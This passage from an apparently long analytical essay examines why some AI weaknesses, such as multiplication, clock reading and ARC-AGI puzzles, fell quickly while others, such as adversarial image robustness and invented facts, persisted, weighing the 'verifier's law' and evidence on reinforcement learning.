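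The 2025 paper derives a more general limit from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Suppose the model has to sort statements into true and false. Half come from the training text, which the proof assumes is free of errors, and half are random plausible falsehoods. If it misjudges a share m of them, the share e of false statements among those it produces itself satisfies

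e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and is usually small after this stage. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. A model that misjudged 10% of statements about birthdays would therefore produce false ones at a rate of at least 19.7% minus δ.

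A finished chatbot can avoid inventing facts despite this limit. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and later training could teach a model to give that answer whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday, with p = 1/365, raises the expected score.

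Nine of the ten widely used tests examined, including Humanity's Last Exam and the hardest problems in MATH, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for an answer with invented details.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so a guess earns

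p − 9(1 − p)

points on average. This is positive only if p is above 0.9, and a guess with even odds loses 4 points. They want established tests to adopt this scoring, because a separate test for hallucinations would leave the incentive to guess in place everywhere else. They contrast this with models that start too many replies with "Certainly". One dedicated test can deal with that habit, since dropping the word hardly affects other scores.

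The argument about incentives is sound within its limits, but it is theoretical. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both kinds of scoring to measure the difference. Developers can also reward "I don't know" in their own training, however public tests score that answer, so the tests explain the problem only to the extent that developers train for high scores on them.

Ordinary accuracy scores can't show whether invented facts have become rarer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* includes the model's result on AA-Omniscience Accuracy, a knowledge test that rewards factual recall. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 55 right. The second model has higher accuracy, but it gives 45 false answers and the first gives only 10.

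A quick collapse would appear as a drop in the number of false answers. Tests designed to count false answers "have struggled to gain traction", according to the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which Kalai and colleagues quote. The case for calling invented facts resistant therefore rests mainly on a statement by OpenAI's own researchers that the problem persisted after at least three years of work, rather than on a consistent series of error rates. That statement is little help in judging how often the models of late 2026 invent facts.

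### Slightly altered images

Scores are much better documented for image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, can make a classifier name the wrong object. They measure progress by *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures a classifier still gets right after someone alters them to mislead it. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. An alteration may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

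Researchers clearly targeted this weakness. The main defense, adversarial training, dates from 2014 and involves training the classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. That cut errors roughly in half, but nearly a decade after the defense appeared, the best classifiers still failed on 29% of altered pictures.

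More computing power alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it improves robust accuracy less than it improves ordinary accuracy. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best methods, which worked less well after small changes to the training setup.

Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited training pictures of ideal quality. In a small study with people, the original label no longer fit about 10% of the altered pictures. If a picture of a cat no longer looks like one after it is altered, a classifier shouldn't get credit for saying "cat". The realistic target is therefore about 90%, and the record of 71% was still well below that.

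*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers that reached between 27% and 64% on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, and between 16% and 54% on those from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Other classifiers had already reached 71%, so these figures don't show how far the record has moved since 2024.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the robust classifiers scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower than classifiers of the same design without the defense. A developer whose users mostly submit ordinary photographs therefore has a reason not to use the defense.

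Vulnerability to altered images is the clearest example of a resistant weakness. Progress was slow even though researchers agreed on a test, worked on it for years and published their scores. CIFAR-10, the image collection used in the test, is very simple by current standards, so the difficulty of the pictures can't explain the slow progress.

### Analog clocks

Clock reading improved much faster once there was a well-known test for it. Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 and tested eleven models and five people on it. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while people read 89.1%. The typical human error was three minutes, compared with an hour for the best model.

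The best score had reached 50.1% when Stanford HAI reported on the test in early 2026. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 66.7%, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). The score for people was then 90.7%. Safar had rerun and expanded the test in the meantime, so small differences between the scores mean little, but a rise of 53 percentage points is far too large to result from those changes.

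Written reasoning, which helped a lot with multiplication and competition problems, did not help with reading clocks. In an older results table on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B scored 39.4% in its standard version and 14.4% in its "Thinking" version. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. A model that has misjudged where the hands point can't correct the mistake by reasoning about the wrong positions. But that doesn't explain why the reasoning versions did worse, and the versions may differ in other ways.

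Illingworth argues that the gap closed because somebody made clock reading a benchmark. Each question has a right answer, and developers can generate as many labeled pictures of clocks as they like. The timing fits this explanation, but GPT-5.6 Sol still misread a third of the clocks, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained it specifically on clocks. General progress in reading images could have produced the same improvement.

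There is better evidence that developers had neglected clocks before then. *Lost in Time* (February 2025) reviewed the main tests for models that read images and found that none specifically covered clocks or calendars. A few months later, Fu, González and colleagues suggested in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025) that models failed because their training included too few pictures of clocks showing different times.

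Image generators provide some support for this explanation. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 generators for pictures of three clocks without naming a time, and all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Even when the prompt gave three different times in digits, the 20 most current generators drew all three correctly in only 34% of the pictures. Adding a drawing of the correct dial to the prompt raised this to 75%. Drawing a clock is a different task from reading one, but models trained on the same kinds of photographs may well have the same gap in their training data.

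Cazzaniga used two AI readers to check the pictures, and they agreed on at least 96% of the dials. They could have agreed on wrong answers if both were biased toward 10:10, but two poor readers would seldom give the same wrong time for other settings. Current models may therefore read plain, clear dials much better than the more varied clocks in ClockBench.

Not everyone had ignored the problem. *Lost in Time* cites a 2022 system built specially to read clocks in photographs and videos, and a large set of computer-generated clock pictures from 2024. The Allen Institute for AI included such pictures when it trained its first Molmo model. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) tested a later version, Molmo2-8B, along with other models on clean pictures of clocks:

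| Model | Within 1 minute | Within 5 minutes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.8% | 40.4% | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.0% | 41.0% | 63 minutes |
| Molmo2-8B | 39.4% | 63.6% | 32 minutes |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with the paper's own method | 67.2% | 77.6% | 24 minutes |

Dedicated work clearly helped. A small Qwen model went from one correct reading in six to two in three, and did three times as well as one of Google's leading models. But it had not learned to read every clock. Although 77.6% of its readings were within five minutes, its large average error means the rest must have been off by about 100 minutes on average. The share of Molmo2-8B's readings that were within one minute fell to 18.0% on a harder version of the test. Fu and colleagues also found that training on clock pictures carried over poorly to unfamiliar clocks.

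Clock reading is therefore better described as neglected up to 2025, at least by the largest companies. Since then, the best score has risen too fast for the weakness to count as resistant, but not far enough to count as a quick collapse. If serious work began with the launch of ClockBench, the two-year limit for a quick collapse runs until September 2027.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles looked resistant for much longer than clocks did. The researcher François Chollet published the original set in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people solved 97% and 98% of the private test puzzles. AI systems did far worse until late 2024, when an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved most of the set.

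The first set of puzzles lasted five years from publication, but only months from the start of the ARC Prize in 2024. Either figure could be how long developers had been targeting it, depending on what counts as serious work. Researchers had held small contests for years before the ARC Prize, which was larger and offered substantial prize money.

Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, was meant to be harder for machines but still manageable for people. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 solved only 3% in May 2025. In 2026 GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% at $1.87 per puzzle, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6% at $13.62. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets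 Dumb*. The leading models' failure rate had dropped quickly, from 97% to about 4% in 18 months.

Much smaller systems made similar progress. ARC Prize contestants must run their systems on limited hardware without internet access. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and that four teams passed 85%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran an open model on four processors for up to twelve hours. Several copies of the model worked separately, each writing and testing programs that turn one grid into the other, and a further step then reviewed their solutions and revised the answers. The score therefore belongs to the tool condition. Frieder attributes it to many improvements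 in design and training rather than to any single one.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the still pictures with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. People can solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch.

By July, OpenAI was openly working on the test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly. The official setup discarded the model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condensed the conversation when it grew too long. These two changes tripled the score without any change to the model itself.

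ARC Prize now reports results for both setups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
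|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap between the columns is much larger than the effect of extra reasoning. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, the amount it reasoned at each move hardly mattered. When it had to rely on its notes, it did worse with low effort than with none. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on that measure.

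Both scores are worth reporting. The adapted setup seems fair as a comparison with people, who also remember their thinking from the previous move. Its higher score did not come from more computation, since its best run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run cost $26,000. The standard setup makes companies easier to compare because none of them can use its own memory system. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to manage with notes alone.

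By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in the adapted setup, where the weakness is gone, and 70.3% in the standard one. The often-quoted rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months therefore reflects both better models and a better setup. The rise in the standard setup alone was very fast, but the weakness has not yet collapsed there.

ARC-AGI can also seem more resistant than it is because its designers keep replacing the puzzles. They look for tasks that people find easy and current models find hard, so scores on each new set start low. In June of 2024, 2025 and 2026, one could truthfully say that AI had not solved ARC-AGI, but "ARC-AGI" meant a different set each time.

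In mid-2024, five years of results supported calling the original puzzles resistant, but o3's results overturned that judgment within months. The label describes only how long a weakness has lasted so far, so it always needs a date. Altered images were still resistant in 2024, and invented facts were in September 2025, but this may no longer be true for the newest systems.

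## Whether checkable answers explain the difference

A common explanation for why some weaknesses collapse quickly is that software can check the answers. A computer can mark a multiplication problem or an AIME answer in a fraction of a second, so a model can practice on millions of problems without anyone reading its work.

### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). Under Wei's "verifier's law", the easier it is to check a task's results, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

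Tasks differ a lot in how hard it is to check an answer compared with producing one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand takes about as much work as adding them. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can claim that a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy, but testing that would take years.

Jason Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

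- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- The checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The score shows how good a solution is, not only whether it passes.

Writing an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and writing test cases does the same for a programming problem. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes a programming task that comes with its own tests, which is checkable as it stands, from a competition problem, which is checkable only by someone who already has the answer. Developers can therefore use answer keys to train on old competition problems, but not on problems that nobody has solved.

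Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argues that traditional software automates whatever a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate whatever a developer can verify. He says progress on a task depends on how well a model can practice it, which requires that the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Karpathy thinks this is why progress is so uneven, with mathematics and programming far ahead of tasks that call for creativity, strategy or common sense.

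Applied to the weaknesses that collapsed and those that lasted, the argument goes like this:

1. Training quickly improves performance on any task that a program can score cheaply and reliably.
2. The weaknesses that collapsed quickly were in tasks of this kind.
3. The weaknesses that lasted were in tasks that are hard to score.
4. Ease of scoring therefore explains the difference.

### Perfect answers and failed training

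Multiplying two four-digit numbers meets all five of Jason Wei's conditions. A calculator supplies the correct product, and the number of correct digits shows how close a wrong answer came. Yet the small transformer that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers almost always failed. The same network learned to multiply perfectly with a different training method.

The verifier's law is about reinforcement learning, whereas this was supervised fine-tuning, where the correct answer shows the model what every digit should have been. That is more information than a pass/fail mark provides. If the network couldn't learn the procedure from complete answers, it would hardly have done better with pass/fail marks alone.

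The result shows that reliable scoring is not enough to make training easy, but it does not refute the prediction that AI will eventually solve such tasks.

### Why some attempts have to succeed

Reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards also needs some successes to start from, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and each succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success is

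1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

If a model solves a problem in 1 of 10 attempts on average, a group of 64 attempts will produce about six successes, and the chance of at least one is 99.9%. If it succeeds in only 1 of 100,000, that chance falls to 0.064%, and a developer would need about 1,560 groups, or 100,000 attempts, to expect one success. The checker is equally fast and accurate in both cases, but only the first model gets regular feedback.

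*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this on three small language models. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in turn to 58213 gives 82135 and then 12135. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

Qu first taught the models each operation separately, until they made almost no mistakes. None of them then solved any of 150 new combined problems in 64 attempts each. Other versions of the models also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of combined problems. All versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded before and after it:

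| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Gemma is only an apparent exception. It improved from zero without any combined examples, but Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, and it was enough to start the learning. The two Qwen models could do both operations just as well but learned nothing. The models are tiny and the task is artificial, but the experiment cleanly isolates the effect of initial successes.

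Partial credit can help when a model has no successes to learn from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on an old computer game, in which a program has to sort robots by the colored patterns they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions to them. Qwen3-4B solved none of the problems in 128 attempts, and pass/fail rewards didn't help. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of test cases its programs passed. It still solved almost no problems completely, but it now had a few successes to build on when they switched back to pass/fail rewards. It solved under 1% of the problems for about 450 more training steps, and then its score rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

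This makes Jason Wei's fifth condition, a score that shows degrees of quality, more important than his essay suggests. Wei writes that most tests don't meet it, but that developers can get a graded score by averaging pass/fail results over many examples. Averaging doesn't help when a model fails every example, because the score is still zero.

Partial credit is not always enough either. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce an exact string of characters. It received a higher reward when its output needed fewer single-character changes to match the target. One model's average reward climbed steadily to about 0.6, but it never produced the exact string.

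### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new or only strengthens what the model already does occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

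A made-up example shows how training can make a model better at one problem and worse at another. Before training, the model solves Problem A in 10% of its attempts and Problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average chance of success within 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

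Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable but did not give them new ways of reasoning. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly found that current training methods mostly preserve this range instead of expanding it.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement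 learning than before it at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. In a large group of attempts, the average advantage of those with sound reasoning is then

(1 − q)(α − β) / σ

Here q is the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The value is positive whenever α is greater than β, so rewarding correct answers also makes sound reasoning more common, even though nobody checks the reasoning. The proof assumes that some attempts in the group succeed and others fail, so it does not apply to a model that always fails.

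Guessing cannot account for all of Yue and colleagues' results, though. They read the original model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. Wen and colleagues relied on an eight-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, although they checked some of its judgments by hand.

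In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they started from. Yang divided the change in each model's score into three parts: finishing an answer before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. When the limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing in time. When there was enough room, it came mainly from being right more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets, even though eight failed attempts is a low bar for calling a problem beyond a model. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as newly solved after Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions.

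Other experiments did find new abilities. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual, and it solved some tasks that the original model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solver is an even clearer case, since it went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving nearly everything.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a similar result with a little help from a stronger model. They looked for problems that a model could barely solve, or narrowly failed to solve, in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed the model solutions to about 20 of these problems, written by the stronger model, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of competition problems solved at least once in 256 attempts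 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability presumably came from the stronger model.

Earlier stages of training also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the usual sequence of training on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning raised the share of grade-school problems solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved within 32. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained model raised both.

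Results from tasks in which a model searches for information over many steps also look promising but are harder to interpret. *KARL* (2026) reports that, on average, the better of a trained model's two attempts beat the best of the original model's sixteen. That is a large improvement, but the original model might have caught up with more attempts, because in Yue and colleagues' tests the original models sometimes needed hundreds to do so.

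Most of the evidence fits a middle position, in which pass/fail training alone mainly makes models more reliable, and models gain new abilities when something widens the range of solutions they try, such as partial credit, a teacher's examples or much longer training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that new abilities should be credited to this whole combination, not to reinforcement learning alone. Qu thinks the question has no general answer, because the effect depends on what the model could do beforehand.

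Some weaknesses may have disappeared quickly partly because the models could already do the tasks some of the time and only needed to become more reliable. The base model behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero could already solve some AIME problems, and GPT-4o already counted letters correctly most of the time when the strawberry question became famous.

### Letter counts and proofs

Letter counting was always easy to score, since one line of Python gives the right answer for any word. Yet chatbots kept miscounting for years, until the failure became a popular joke. If easy scoring were enough to make a weakness collapse quickly, this one could have collapsed much earlier.

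Karpathy has since changed the explanation to allow for such cases. In a 2026 talk, published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy attributes uneven progress to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Companies probably leave out many tasks they could score automatically, because being good at them would earn little money. One of the talk's examples is the strawberry question, which Karpathy calls "patched" without giving evidence of how.

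This revision is sensible, but it means that ease of scoring no longer predicts whether or when a company will try training, only how well the training would work if it did. That fits the case of analog clocks, since developers could also have scored clock-reading answers automatically for years.

Olympiad proofs are a problem for the theory in the other direction, because AI improved at them quickly even though they were hard to check. In early 2025 they failed at least two of Jason Wei's conditions, because expert markers needed far more than a few seconds per proof and automatic marks did not track quality. The first gold-medal scores still came within months, and the first perfect scores about a year later.

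A defender of the verifier's law can reply that developers made proofs checkable. DeepSeek trained a model to grade them, and Google DeepMind had earlier used Lean. Jason Wei's essay explicitly allows for making a task easier to check in this way. Karpathy goes further and says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. He suggests that a council of AI judges could score even writing.

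The reply is convincing about DeepSeek, which published its method. It is less certain for OpenAI, which has not explained how it rewarded good proofs. The reply also makes the law much harder to test. If a task counts as easy to check once developers have built a checker for it, then any weakness that collapses can count as support for the law. To avoid this, one has to judge before the work starts how easy a task is to check, and by that standard proofs were hard to check.

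A better version of the theory would be based on how hard it is to build a good enough checker. A checker for letter counts takes a minute to build. DeepSeek needed far more work to build one for proofs, including marks from mathematicians, but it was possible within months. Checking an answer about the diet of bison and broccoli would take years of observation, which no amount of computing power could replace.

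### Altered pictures and invented facts

Some lasting weaknesses are also easy to score. A program can quickly test an image classifier on thousands of altered pictures and give it a graded score. The best result on the standard test was still only 71% after years of work, even though these classifiers had some initial successes.

An obvious objection is that the program tests only known attacks. Each picture in the CIFAR-10 test has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values. An attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8 steps, which allows up to 17 choices per value and up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of one picture. A classifier that withstands every known attack may still fail on a version that none of them produces, so a good score doesn't prove that it is safe. Keles, whose writing on verification Jason Wei recommends, makes the same point about software,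 arguing that automatic tests cover only what someone chose to check and that two people would not write the same tests for the same program.

The reply is correct about what a perfect score would prove, but nobody has achieved one. The 71% is the score against known attacks, and unknown attacks could only lower it. Progress was slow for a task so easy to score, even if one leaves out the altered pictures whose original label no longer fits.

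Invented facts fit the theory better, at least in longer texts. Jason Wei mentions that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Answers to single questions can be easier to check, since a program with a list of birthdays can mark a birthday instantly. But a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random 64 times has about a 16% chance of being right at least once (1 − (364/365)⁶⁴). Rewarding that lucky guess may teach it one birthday, but nothing about anyone else's. In arithmetic, a rewarded solution can teach a method that also works on other problems.

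Jason Wei's evidence for the law has a related weakness. Wei points out that most AI tests are easy to check and that models have solved most of them so far. But he also says that nearly all popular tests of the past decade met the first four conditions, since tests that don't meet them rarely catch on. If so, those conditions can't explain why models solved some tests so much sooner than others. The first ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, lasted five years, although a program could mark every answer by comparing two grids.

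### A weaker claim

Checkable answers explain only part of the difference. The cases suggest that a reliable, easy-to-run checker makes a quick collapse more likely when developers decide to work on a weakness and the model already succeeds occasionally. Without such a checker, developers first have to build one, and the time this takes partly determines how long the weakness lasts.

Even this may overstate the role of checking in some of the progress. Training on more mathematical text greatly improved Minerva's results on the MATH problems, without any rewards for correct answers. But Minerva still failed most of them on a single attempt, and the later models that rarely failed had practiced on problems with known answers.

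The claim would be seriously weakened if a frequent failure became rare within two years even though developers never had a scoring method that agreed with experts. Comic writing would be a good test because people disagree about what is funny and AI judges may not share their taste. A fairer test would cover many weaknesses. Before any work began, researchers would rate how easily a program could score each task and measure how often current models succeeded. If developers then worked equally hard on all the tasks, and failure rates fell no faster on the easily scored ones than on others with similar starting rates, the claim would be wrong.

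Nobody has run such a test. The evidence for the weaker claim is about half a dozen weaknesses, which people picked out after they knew how quickly each had fallen. Jason Wei's stronger prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem meeting all five conditions within "the next few years", is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a stubborn problem isn't solvable. That excuse is less plausible for altered pictures, since people can still recognize most of them.

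## Other explanations of the difference

Ease of checking can't explain why models multiply far better when they write out their working first, since a calculator can check the answer just as easily either way. Other features might explain why some weaknesses collapsed and others lasted. A weakness might collapse quickly if the task splits into small steps that a model can write down, or if ordinary software can do it. It might also help if developers can generate as many practice problems as they like, if the task stays the same after a fix, with nobody searching for new ways to make the model fail, or if success brings publicity or revenue.

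### Small written steps

The best evidence that written steps matter comes from testing one model on one task with different amounts of reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* did this with GPT-5, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| Calculation | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 76.6% | 98.4% |
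| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% |

GPT-5 had the same training at both settings, so its training can't explain why it multiplied so much worse at one of them. The verifier's law may still help explain how GPT-5 learned to write useful steps, since checkable answers probably made that training possible. Differences in training may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's multiplication score rose only from 20.6% to 42.2% when it was allowed to write steps, since steps help little if a model carries them out badly.

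Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee success either. Calculating a standard deviation takes only simple steps: subtracting the mean from each number, squaring the differences, averaging them and taking the square root. GPT-5 still got about two in three wrong with maximal reasoning. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a Gemini model used 21.3 times as many tokens at its high thinking setting as at its minimal one, but did worse on some tasks.

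The explanation is also harder to apply to proofs. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview recorded soon after the 2025 IMO, Alexander Wei said that models were better at problems made up of many smaller steps than at hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, which often need a leap of insight. The results fit this, since the two problems that Google DeepMind's systems failed to solve in 2024 were both in combinatorics, and so was Problem 6 in 2025. But several systems solved all six problems in 2026, so the need for insight did not stop them for long.

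Any finished proof is a series of small steps. The schoolbook method for long multiplication supplies each step, but a model writing a proof has to find them. The description "split into small steps" therefore fits proofs less well than multiplication, although writing does let a model try an approach, correct a mistake and start again.

### An external memory for long sums

Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, separated written steps from tools more carefully. They worked mainly with networks that, unlike transformers, have a memory of fixed size. One was Mamba, a recent design, and another was the LSTM, a much older one. The researchers gave each network an external memory that held the question and everything the network had written. To add two numbers, the network:

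1. moves one pointer to the last digit of each number
2. reads the two digits and adds them, along with any carry
3. writes down the resulting digit and the new carry
4. moves both pointers one place to the left and repeats the process until no digits remain
5. copies out the answer, which it has written backwards, in the right order.

The training examples showed every one of these actions, for numbers of at most five digits. Mamba and the LSTM then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Malach and colleagues also trained Mamba on the same sums in other ways:

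| What Mamba learned to write | Sums of up to 5 digits | Longer sums |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | perfect | little or no success |
| The answer alone, last digit first | perfect | little or no success |
| One command to a calculator | perfect | little or no success |
| All the steps, without the memory | poor | little or no success |
| All the steps, with the memory | perfect | perfect at 1,000 digits |

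The answers were equally easy to check in every version, so ease of checking can't explain these differences. Written steps alone can't explain them either, because Mamba did badly when it had to write the steps without the memory. It succeeded when it could look up the digits and each step needed only two digits and a carry.

A network with a fixed memory can't pass on a number too long for it to store, which would explain the calculator's surprising failure. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states, so if the network always responds to a given state in the same way, it can give at most 2ᵇ different answers after reading the question. The number of possible sums grows about tenfold with each extra digit and eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Malach and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Repeated access to an external memory removes the limit, because the network no longer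 has to hold the whole number at once.

Transformer-based chatbots can look back at the question while writing a command to a calculator, so this limit doesn't apply to them in the same way. But transformers in the study learned the same steps with the same memory and still failed on longer sums, so a suitable procedure isn't enough unless the network learns to repeat it reliably. The networks were also small, and the researchers gave them the whole procedure, which nobody could do for an unsolved olympiad problem.

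Even Mamba did less well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks in which each extra disk doubles the number of moves. After training on puzzles with up to eight disks, the best of ten runs solved 49% of puzzles with twelve. A solution for twelve disks takes more than 385,000 tokens, and a single wrong token counted as a failure.

### Ordinary software

Letting a model run code can fix a weakness without any retraining. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, made far fewer mistakes on Bie and colleagues' long sums when it could run Python.

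Software helps only with the part of a task that the model can hand over to it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* points out that code makes the calculation exact, but the model still has to turn the question into the right code. That is why Codex, using Python, failed on nearly 40% of the word problems in GSM-Hard.

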